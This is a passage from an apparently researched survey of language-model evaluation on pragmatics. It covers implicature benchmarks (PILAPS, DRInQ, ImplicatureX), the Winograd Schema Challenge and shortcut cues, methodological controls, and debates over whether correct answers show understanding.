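Guessing gives 50%, so most of these models were not far above chance. Ruis and colleagues conclude that training with a separate instruction for each example is what helps. The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, because OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4 or how large it is. The two Cohere models have the same number of parameters, which makes them the fairest comparison in the study. Without examples, the instruction-trained version was less than two points better, and its advantage grew to ten points only when the prompt showed what kind of answer to give. Some of the apparent lack of pragmatic ability was probably confusion about the task. Ruis and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached the human level when it reasoned step by step.

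### Sitcom dialogue and literal mistakes

A yes-no test can show that a model misunderstood a reply, but not how. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) published a test in *PILAPS* in which each wrong option represents a kind of mistake. In one item, Lenny asks his date where she lives as they say goodbye, and she replies, "I live on the moon." The right explanation is that she does not want him to have her address. A literal reader would choose the option that she is an alien. A reader who looked for a hidden meaning but found the wrong one might choose the option that she is uneducated.

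PILAPS has 943 items in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 are constructed items, written for a test, and 718 are yes-no exchanges from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used. The other 60 are extended dialogues from a sitcom, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, with 20 items each for humour, irony and violations of Grice's maxims. Ten native speakers of each language answered the sitcom items.

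Cao and colleagues tested eight models with built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. All eight did worse on the sitcom items than on constructed items of the same three kinds, in both languages. These are averages over the three kinds for the four largest models:

| Reader | English, constructed | English, sitcom | Chinese, constructed | Chinese, sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% | 95.9% | 90.0% |
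| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% | 84.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | 50.6% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.9% | 40.6% | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| People | | 76.7% | | 82.5% |

Guessing would score about 23%, so Llama's result on the Chinese sitcom is no better than chance. Across the whole benchmark, the four models from English-speaking developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four Chinese models did slightly better in Chinese than in English.

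Most models fell short of the native speakers, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did not. In English it scored 78% on humour, 95% on irony and 87% on the maxims, compared with 66%, 85% and 79% for people. In Chinese it led on humour (85% to 66.5%) and irony (95% to 90%) and was one point behind on the maxims (90% to 91%). With 20 items of each kind, one item is worth five points, so the one-point deficit is no evidence of a real difference and the smaller leads are only weak evidence. The human scores are also an imprecise measure of human ability, since they come from ten students at one university, who were told to go with their first natural interpretation.

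Gemini's training data may also have included the scripts. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, but they kept the wording of the dialogue, and transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are online. This matters most for humour, where the right answer is the joke from the script. In one scene, a man whose relationship has just ended asks his friend what the bright side is, and the friend replies, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." A model that had memorised the line could choose it without understanding why it is funny. Memorisation would help less with irony and the maxims, because the researchers wrote the answer options for those. Gemini's lead in English was about as large on those questions.

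The drop in the models' scores from constructed to sitcom items is hard to interpret because the native speakers did not answer the constructed items. They found the sitcom items difficult too, so their scores might also have fallen. Cao and colleagues point out that difficulty alone cannot explain the models' low scores, since people did better on the same items. This argument holds for most of the models but not for Gemini.

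The labelled options make it possible to compare mistakes. In every category, a larger share of the models' errors than of people's were literal readings:

| Sitcom items | Literal share of models' errors | Literal share of people's errors |
|---|---|---|
| English humour | 37.5% | 20.6% |
| English irony | 54.3% | 44.8% |
| English maxims | 65.2% | 59.5% |
| Chinese humour | 29.6% | 11.9% |
| Chinese irony | 75.6% | 15.0% |
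| Chinese maxims | 35.9% | 16.7% |

The contrast is striking in Chinese, although people made few errors there and their 15.0% represents only three of 20 wrong answers. For English irony and maxims, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The models' column combines the errors of all eight models, and the weak ones made most of them. For Gemini alone, literal readings averaged 47% of errors in English and 17% in Chinese, compared with 42% and 15% for people. Gemini made only 24 errors in English and 18 in Chinese, but these results suggest that the literal bias occurs mainly in weaker models.

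Gemini scored 85.8% on the English yes-no exchanges, about the same as the 86.2% that people averaged in the study by Ruis and colleagues. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.8%, nine points below a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, though it beat that model on every other English task. Perhaps it did badly because it had to reply with only an option number, without reasoning first. Asking the models to reason first raised their average on the English exchanges from 70.4% to 76.1%.

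### The same question in different situations

In PILAPS each remark appears in only one setting, so a model might learn that a particular phrase usually means a particular thing. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the words the same and changes the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a video game, but when a panicked student asks her classmates, it is closer to a confession that she hasn't done hers.

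GPT-4o wrote most of the material, starting from 30 everyday questions chosen by hand. It produced 300 questions, and for each it invented situations in which someone could ask the question with a different aim, such as to offer, warn or insult, and wrote down what the speaker would be implying. All five answer options for an item are things the question could mean in some situation, so a model has to use the situation to choose. Five people then answered each item, and the answer key uses their choice, not GPT-4o's. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of the five agreed and selected 400 hard ones for their main comparison.

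| Reader | Accuracy on the 400 hard items |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5 nano | 45% |
| People | 88% |

The paper's introduction gives different figures, with GPT-4o as the best model at 76% and people at 89%. The results table lists all twelve models and is probably more reliable.

The 21-point gap between o3 and people depends a lot on how Arai and Ren chose the items. They picked many of the hard ones because people had disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o intended. On those hard items, people's choice matched GPT-4o's only 27% of the time, compared with 94% on the rest. Models whose interpretations match GPT-4o's are bound to do badly on items chosen this way. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set.

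The selection also keeps the human score high. If at least four out of five people agree on every item, and their choice becomes the answer key, their average cannot be lower than 80%. The 88% appears to come from these same annotators. If so, it measures how often they agreed on items chosen for agreement, and does not show that people in general would get 88% of such questions right.

Many of the models' mistakes come from reading an implied meaning into a remark that people took at face value. In one item, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a simple request, but a model chose the option in which the parent apologises for not considering the child's love of music. In another, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do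 you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while a model interpreted it as an insult about not being able to manage alone.

So models seem too literal in PILAPS and too imaginative in DRInQ. The test items explain much of this difference. The sitcom lines are jokes, sarcasm and evasions, so the literal option is wrong, and a reader who misses the point will often choose it. The hard items in DRInQ include many for which GPT-4o wrote a hidden meaning that people then rejected as too strong. A model can over-interpret only when a test offers a tempting but wrong hidden meaning. In both tests, the weaker models have trouble judging how much interpretation a situation supports, and either kind of test alone would give a misleading picture of which way they err.

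### Taking an implicature back

When Ben adds "in fact, all of them", Ana has to drop a conclusion he never stated. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether models can do this. Its dataset, ImplicatureX, has 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels it. Of these, 46 are inferences from "some" to "not all", 31 are causal links implied in newspaper articles, 144 are two-turn exchanges from earlier datasets, and 50 come from recorded telephone conversations. The researchers wrote some of the cancellations themselves.

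In one exchange, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with. Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that Bo could help by buying them. Aya then adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now." Cai probably no longer needs the help, but Aya has not contradicted herself.

Let b be the implied belief, c the context, u the remark that implies b, and u× the remark that cancels it. A model reads the exchange and says whether b is true or false, and P is the probability it gives to each answer. There are three measures:

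- Recognition: P(b | c, u) > P(¬b | c, u). After the first remark, the model considers b more likely true than false.
- Cancellation: P(b | c, u) > P(b | c, u, u×). The second remark lowers the probability of b.
- Belief update: both conditions hold for the same item.

Some invented probabilities for the belief that Bo could help by buying drinks show what counts as a success:

| After the first remark | After the second | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
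|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | no | yes | no |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | yes | no | no |

The second row shows a weakness in the definition. The model still gives a 75% probability that Bo should buy the drinks, but it passes because any fall in probability counts. This rule follows the theory, in which a speaker can weaken or withdraw an implicature. But in practice, a model that passed this way would still tell Bo to buy the drinks.

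The largest recent models did about as well as people at recognising the "some" inferences and the causal links. On the two-turn exchanges, the best of them, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, recognised 81% to people's 91%. On the telephone conversations they did much worse:

| Reader | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 42% | 84% | 40% |
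| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 44% | 36% | 34% |
| People | 78% | 92% | 72% |

With only 50 of these items, the scores are imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p over n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Llama's recognition score this is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.07, which gives a 95% range of roughly 46% to 74%. For people it is about 0.06. If we treat the two scores as independent, their 18-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is only just large enough to take seriously. The 32-point difference in belief update between people and the best large models is more than three standard errors and is very unlikely to be chance. Scores of 42% to 48% are too close to 50% to support Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' claim that nearly all the large models recognised these implicatures less often than random guessing would.

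Qwen falls short of people in the belief-update column almost entirely because it draws fewer implicatures, not because it keeps them after a speaker has withdrawn them. It recognised 21 of the 50 implicatures and lowered its probability for 20 of those 21, while people recognised 39 and lowered their ratings for 36. Failure to draw the inference explains less of Llama's shortfall, since Llama recognised 30 implicatures but lowered its probability for only 18.

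### Three problems with the ImplicatureX scores

"True" is always the right answer in the recognition test, so a model's bias towards "true" or "false" can raise or lower its score regardless of what it has understood. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored zero on all four kinds of implicature, presumably because it always preferred "false". Some other small models did better than the large ones. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters recognised 70% of the implicatures from telephone conversations and had a belief-update score of 54%. But when the researchers removed the conversation and asked about the belief alone, the model answered "true" for 92% of these items.

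The same check shows that high scores on the "some" items are no evidence that a model inferred "not all" from "some". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both scored 100% on these items without seeing the remark that contained the word. One of the beliefs is that some places, but not all, tax a certain thing heavily, which most people would guess without being told.

A second problem is that the researchers scored people and models differently. People rated how likely each belief was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers adjusted each person's ratings so that zero was that person's own average. They counted an implicature as recognised if its average adjusted rating was above zero. To get the same credit, a model had to answer that the belief was more likely true than false. Half of the test items each person saw included a cancellation, which lowered that person's average, so someone who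 gave every ordinary item a 4, the midpoint of the scale, and every cancelled one a 2 would have counted as recognising every implicature. People also had six practice items and had to try again if they rated one of them the wrong way. Their lead over the models would probably shrink if both had to meet the same standard, though nobody has measured by how much.

A third difficulty affected the GPT models. For open models the researchers could read off exact probabilities, so even a tiny fall counted as a cancellation. For the GPT models they asked each question ten times and used the share of "true" answers. If a model answered "false" all ten times after the first remark, the share could not fall any further, and the item counted as a failure to recognise the cancellation. Another experiment replaced the cancelling remark with an explicit one, such as "I'm not saying that you could help".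 On the telephone conversations, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 90% with these remarks, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored only 50%. The scoring method probably explains this gap, since it is hard to believe that GPT-5.4 is that much worse at understanding "I'm not saying".

A similar effect weakens the conclusion that models are better at keeping beliefs than changing them. When the follow-up was irrelevant, GPT-5.4 with reasoning kept its original judgement on 96% of the telephone items. When the follow-up supported the implicature, the share of "true" answers rose on only 32%. But a judgement counted as kept if the share of "true" answers stayed on the same side of 50%, while that share could not rise on items where the model had already answered "true" ten times out of ten.

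Some of the telephone items are also debatable. According to the answer key, "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker's family plays golf near home. Many listeners would make that guess, but others would want more evidence, so a model that answers "false" has not clearly misunderstood the speaker.

### Why the gap to people varies

Depending on the study, models are ahead of people, slightly behind or far behind. One reason is that the studies tested different models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only model to beat the native speakers overall in PILAPS, was not in either of the other two studies. But all three tested Llama 3.3 70B, which makes it possible to see how much the gap changes when the model stays the same:

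| Test | Guessing | Llama 3.3 70B | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILAPS, English sitcom | 23% | 41% | 77% | 36 points behind |
| DRInQ, hard items | 20% | 58% | 88% | 30 points behind |
| ImplicatureX recognition, telephone | 50% | 60% | 78% | 18 points behind |
| ImplicatureX recognition, two-turn exchanges | 50% | 77% | 91% | 14 points behind |
| ImplicatureX recognition, newspaper articles | 50% | 94% | 90% | 3 points ahead |

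Since the model is the same in every row, the differences must come from the items, the format and the way each study measured people. The number of options explains some of the differences, because the gap can't be as large on a test with two options as on one with five. The choice of model matters just as much. On the English sitcom items, the eight models in PILAPS scored between 33% and 87%.

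Reasoning made little difference in most of these comparisons. On the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 recognised 44% of the implicatures with or without it, while Qwen 3 32B fell from 48% to 42% with reasoning, a difference of three items. On the two-turn exchanges, GPT-5.4 gained four points. The researchers limited Qwen's reasoning to 512 tokens, which may have been too little to help. In DRInQ, the reasoning model o3 came first, but DeepSeek's reasoning model was only two points ahead of its ordinary one.

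None of the three studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. GPT-5.4 dates from March, and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in DRInQ's comparison are older than that. The low scores on DRInQ and on the telephone conversations therefore may not reflect what current models can do. Gemini's results suggest that newer models could do considerably better on both, but this is a guess until someone tests them.

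### Telling a model how to interpret

Researchers have also tried to improve the answers by changing the prompt. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a short summary of a theory of implicature into the prompt and told the model to reason in line with it. They used 520 items from PragMega, the collection that also supplied the constructed English items in PILAPS. To check that the theory itself was responsible, they also tried unrelated theories and invented ones. One invented theory holds that the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing, so that anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o and of phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters:

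| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| Think step by step | 87.7% | 77.5% |
| Follow this summary of Grice's theory | 94.0% | 87.7% |
| Follow this summary of relevance theory | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Follow Grice's theory (no summary) | 90.2% | 79.6% |
| Follow the distance theory (no summary) | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Follow this summary of the distance theory | 86.9% | 67.8% |
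| Follow graph theory (no summary) | 84.0% | 73.3% |

Both real summaries worked clearly better than anything else, so their content matters. But without a summary, the invented theory did as well as Grice's, perhaps because the word "pragmatic" in its name, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", was enough of a hint that the answer was not the literal one. The summaries make this hint explicit by explaining that speakers often mean something other than what they say, which helps a lot on a test made up of irony, metaphor, deceit, indirect requests and broken maxims. Sato and colleagues did not include ordinary literal remarks, on which the same advice might lead to worse answers. The results also don't favour either theory, since the two summaries performed almost equally well with GPT-4o.

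Cao and colleagues tried two other prompts on PILAPS. Asking models to think step by step slightly raised the share of their errors that were literal readings, while asking them to consider what the speaker thinks, feels or intends lowered it. The second prompt also raised average accuracy on the sitcom items, from 49.6% to 52.9% in English and from 47.9% to 53.8% in Chinese. However, avoiding a literal reading did not always lead to the right one, and on the constructed items a larger share of the remaining errors were wrong guesses about a hidden meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly worse on the whole benchmark with either prompt.

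Because the models tested on DRInQ tended to read too much into a situation, Arai and Ren wrote prompts to counter this. In one, they tell the model to be charitable about the speaker's motives. In another, they warn it not to draw conclusions from details that have little to do with the question, and in a third, they have it consider the question by itself before adding the context. With their best prompt, GPT-5 nano's score on the full set of items rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 mini's from 71% to 81%, while larger models' scores hardly changed. GPT-5 nano's starting score is suspiciously low, since it got 45% on the hard items alone with a different prompt. Part of its improvement may come from following the instructions better.

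A conversational model also has to act on what it infers. Someone who types "I don't know how to start this assignment" probably wants advice, although the sentence is not a request. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, gave five older models 30 such messages, with and without a note on whether the user was implicitly seeking information, seeking guidance or expressing a feeling. The 84 participants rated the replies written with the note as more relevant and of higher quality. However, the researchers supplied the correct category, so an assistant would get this benefit in practice only if it could first identify the category itself.

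## What a correct answer shows about understanding

A high score on any of these tests shows that a system's answers usually match the answer key. Showing that the system understands the conversation requires a separate argument. Researchers debated this question most thoroughly over a pronoun test that its designers believed no program could pass without thinking.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

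In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that the Turing test rewards evasion and that judges can disagree about the same transcript. Their test uses short sentences with one pronoun and two possible referents. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase.

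Two sentences like these form a Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. His 1972 thesis contains the original pair, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" instead of "feared". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, presumably because they know why a council might refuse a permit.

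The designers relied on the changed word to make shortcuts fail. A program that always picks the nearer candidate gets exactly one sentence of each pair right, so it averages 50% on a test that uses one sentence from each pair at random. Word statistics shouldn't help much either, because "big" and "small" occur in similar contexts. The designers also excluded sentences with obvious giveaways, such as one in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant.

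Levesque and his co-authors claimed that anything that passed would be doing something we would take as a sign of thinking if a person did it. They had considered making the stronger claim that it would very probably be thinking in the full human sense.

### How programs passed it

In a 2016 competition, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. In May 2019 a system based on BERT reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences, and by November the best score was 90.1%. People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another.

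Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported the 90.1% in *WinoGrande*, but doubted that it meant what it seemed to. Other researchers had already found that word associations revealed the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The answer is easy to guess because people talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees. Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 new items from crowdworkers and found subtler patterns, even though other workers had checked each item. One item describes a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting". A program can choose the balls by matching "exciting" with "loved", without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

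To filter out such items, they used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to convert each one into numbers, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data. They discarded items that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right, then repeated the process. On the remaining items, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. With only the words around the blank as input, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

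This 15-point gap does not measure how much of the earlier 90.1% came from cues. Removing items that were easy for RoBERTa was bound to lower its score, and the filter could not separate items that were easy because of a cue from items that were easy because RoBERTa had worked out the answer.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for cues in the original sentences by deleting the two candidates, which leaves nonsense like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande, still chose the right candidate 60.7% of the time. When they gave credit only if the model got both sentences of a pair right, its score on the intact sentences fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

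Those two percentages fit 28 wrong answers, one in each of 28 of the 136 pairs, so RoBERTa never got both sentences of a pair wrong. In every pair it failed, it chose the same candidate for both sentences, as if the changed word made no difference.

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, later conceded that passing it was not good evidence of common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) includes a 2011 email in which Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce clever brute-force methods and no understanding. Davis and Morgenstern think their main mistake was to assume that a program would need common sense to resolve the challenge's pronouns because people use it to do so. They had also decided not to require programs to explain their answers, because nobody had a clear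 way to score explanations.

Some of their examples of what AI systems could not do in 2022 are now out of date, but the point about methods still holds. Because a program could pass without common sense, a pass does not show whether the program had any. Finding out requires controls, extra tests that separate one explanation of a right answer from another.

### Right answers for other reasons

| What might produce the right answer | Control | Warning sign |
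|---|---|---|
| Associations between words, or other cues in the item | Remove the context that a reader needs | The score stays above guessing |
| A general expectation about what is true or sensible | Change one fact so that the answer flips | The answer stays the same |
| Memory of the item | Use new or reworded items | The score drops |
| Clues in the answer options | Ask for a free response | The score drops |

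**Removing context.** The same control showed that two models could get every "some" item in ImplicatureX right without seeing the remark that contained "some". Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019) found in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering* that conversational question answering systems depended heavily on where the previous answer was in the passage. They trained one such system, FlowQA, with the full history, with only the locations of earlier answers, and with no history, always giving it the current question.

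| F1 score | Full history | Locations only | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 64.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| CoQA | 76.9 | 71.5 | 63.4 |

Location alone accounts for about 80% of the benefit of history on QuAC and 60% on CoQA. It is therefore a useful cue, but a system trained with the full history might not use it. To test this, Chiang and colleagues repeated sentences in the passage, which put more distance between one answer and the next without changing the meaning. On QuAC, the scores of systems trained with the full history fell to roughly the level of systems trained with no history, because the full-history systems had largely learned to look near the last answer.

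If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, they should drive, because the car has to be there. Many chatbots recommend walking. But a chatbot that says "drive" may just be biased towards driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for this by asking a second question with one fact changed: the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so they should walk.

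One study tested ten models on 100 everyday scenarios, written in pairs that differ by a word or two. The obvious choice works in one version of each pair but fails in the other because of an unstated constraint.

| Reader | Right with the constraint | Right without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 80% |
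| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 70% |
| People | 96% | 90% | 93% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score with the constraint but ranks fourth of the ten models by average score. All ten models were more likely to act on a constraint that wasn't there than to miss one that was. People's scores are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the scenarios using the same people's ratings.

Few of the implicature tests above include such pairs, but they would be easy to write. Ben's reply about the office could appear once with the keys at home and once with the keys at the office. A model that treats every indirect reply as a "no" would get only the first version right.

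Implausible sentences can also reveal when a reader relies on expectations. In "the dog the cat chased", the cat did the chasing, but a reader who goes by what usually happens will think the dog chased the cat. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), extended thinking raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions about complex sentences by 48.9 points when the sentences were implausible and by 13.7 points when they were plausible. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so thinking longer does not reliably make a model less dependent on expectations.

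The surest way to stop models from memorising test items is to keep the items secret. Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 and had not published them by 2022. Rewording public items is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came at the end, and all ten models compared did worse. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%.

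They checked whether memorisation explained the drop and concluded that it had little effect. The scoring may explain part of the drop. With the original sentences, they compared how probable the words after the blank were given each candidate. With the blank at the end, they had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves, so a word could win just because it is common.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies a similar method to 100 exam questions, in reworded and indirect versions. It assumes that a system that only reasoned would score just as well on these versions. But people may also find an indirect question harder, so they should answer both versions too.

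*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer items in popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. It recommends having the model answer in its own words and using a second model to compare that answer with a reference. Evaluating models this way changed the rankings of several of them.

Free responses work better for questions like "Where are the apples?" than for questions like "What is Ben hinting at?", which may have several good answers. The second model, which grades the responses, can also make mistakes. In the car-wash study, the judge had been told about the hidden constraint, and it marked almost every correct answer wrong when the constraint did not apply.

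### Wrong answers that mislead

A system can also understand an item and still be marked wrong. Gevers and colleagues removed 82 of the 1,267 WinoGrande sentences they examined because the sentences were ungrammatical or broke other rules for schemas. Even a well-formed sentence can mislead a good reader. Kocijan and colleagues quote an article in which the novelist Jim Powell finds letters from a 19th-century novelist, George Meredith, to "his great-great-grandmother". Davis, who wrote most of the published schemas, at first took "his" to mean Meredith's rather than Powell's, though he clearly understands pronouns.

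Other questions have more than one reasonable answer. Levesque and colleagues rejected a sentence in which Frank was pleased when Bill said that "he" had won, because Frank could be pleased for himself or for his friend. When listeners disagree like this, it is fairer to test whether a model's answers split in similar proportions to theirs. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their program with people in this way.

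Unfamiliar formats cause another kind of error. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how someone uses it on a particular occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. Something similar happened when a 2018 benchmark turned Winograd schemas into true-or-false questions, such as whether "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from the sentence about the permit. Systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. By June 2019 the best score was 89.0%, partly because researchers had turned the items back into questions about pronouns, though the models had also improved.

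The human baseline can also make a model look worse than it is. WinoGrande's 94.0% is not an average person's score, because Sakaguchi and colleagues took the majority answer of three people on each item. If three people make mistakes independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

which is about 94% when p is 85%. People tend to stumble over the same items, so the true average is probably between 85% and 94%. A model that scored 88% might therefore be ahead of a typical person while appearing to be six points behind.

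### Reliable use

Controls can rule out particular shortcuts, but whether a correct answer then shows understanding depends on what understanding requires. One view is that understanding means using language correctly across a wide range of situations.

Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divide this ability into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is understanding and using language in the world, which also draws on reasoning and on knowledge of situations and other people. To link "it" in Ben's last line to the wallet, Ana needs formal competence to rule out the keys and functional competence to rule out the office.

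The evidence for the division between formal and functional competence comes from the brain. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on the debate over what such models understand, mentions people with aphasia, who can have trouble with language and still solve logic puzzles or work out what others are thinking. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of 2023 to be surprisingly good at the formal part and patchy at the functional part. Models have improved a great deal since, so that judgment is more dated than the distinction. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates whether the two kinds of competence use different machinery inside a model, as they do in the brain. If they don't, the paper reasons, developers may need new designs or training methods to separate them.

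On this view, a model's success is better evidence of understanding the more consistently it holds up under changes that shouldn't matter. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study that counts against understanding, in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The tag that made models lose track of a second pill is similar, because it works on ordinary texts and fails on slightly unusual ones. The gap between GRICE's two tasks would be another example if a single network had produced both scores.

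The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that using language correctly is never enough to show understanding. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols and give fluent answers without understanding any of them. Levesque and colleagues reply that a system that could produce such complex behaviour without understanding would probably not fit in the universe. This is plausible for open-ended conversation, where nobody could list all the answers in advance, but much less plausible for their own test, which has two options per item.

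### A model of the speaker's mind

Grice's account suggests a stricter requirement. If Ana works out Ben's meaning by asking herself why he chose his words, a system that reaches the same answer without representing what Ben knows and wants has not understood him in the same way.

The test keeps Ben's words the same and changes what he knows, such as whether he counted the cards or only glimpsed them. A model that infers "not all" equally strongly in both cases is relying on the word rather than on what Ben knows. But if most people did the same, that would be evidence against the requirement and for Davis's view that "not all" is largely a matter of convention.

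Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which probes of two small models' activations could read what a character in a story believed separately from what was true. Changing those activations changed the models' answers, so the models were apparently using the information. But models can also wrongly treat a character as mistaken in a story that merely resembles the one about Sally and Anne. This suggests that they sometimes recognise a type of story instead of working out what the character has seen.

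### Grounding in the world

The strictest requirement for understanding is that words connect to something outside language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for this in 2020 with a story that van Duijn and colleagues retell. Two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help with an attacking bear, it cannot give a useful answer because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it is.

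Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Nobody has seen a prime number or justice, and text contains a lot of information about how such concepts relate. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that uses his name. A model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to him in the same way.

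Ellie Pavlick argues that the question is empirical, and an experiment she ran with Roma Patel shows one way to test it. They described a grid to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of words such as "left" and "north". The model then applied other direction words correctly, even when they rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. This is good evidence that text alone can teach how directions relate to one another, because memorised phrases would not explain the result.

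Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with real places will not accept correct answers as evidence of understanding, because no pattern of written answers could show such contact. But the octopus story does predict failure in situations the text never covered, and tests can check that. Asking for advice about bears is no longer a good example, since there is plenty of it online.

Many current models also process images, and some act through software. A model that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on what "delete" means. Van Duijn and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether such experience changes how models represent words.

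The requirement may be less demanding than it sounds for conversations like Ana and Ben's. A reader can follow their exchange without ever having seen the wallet or the office. Bender and Koller could answer that the reader has handled other wallets, which a model trained only on text has not. The dispute is then whether reading what millions of people have written about wallets can substitute for handling one.
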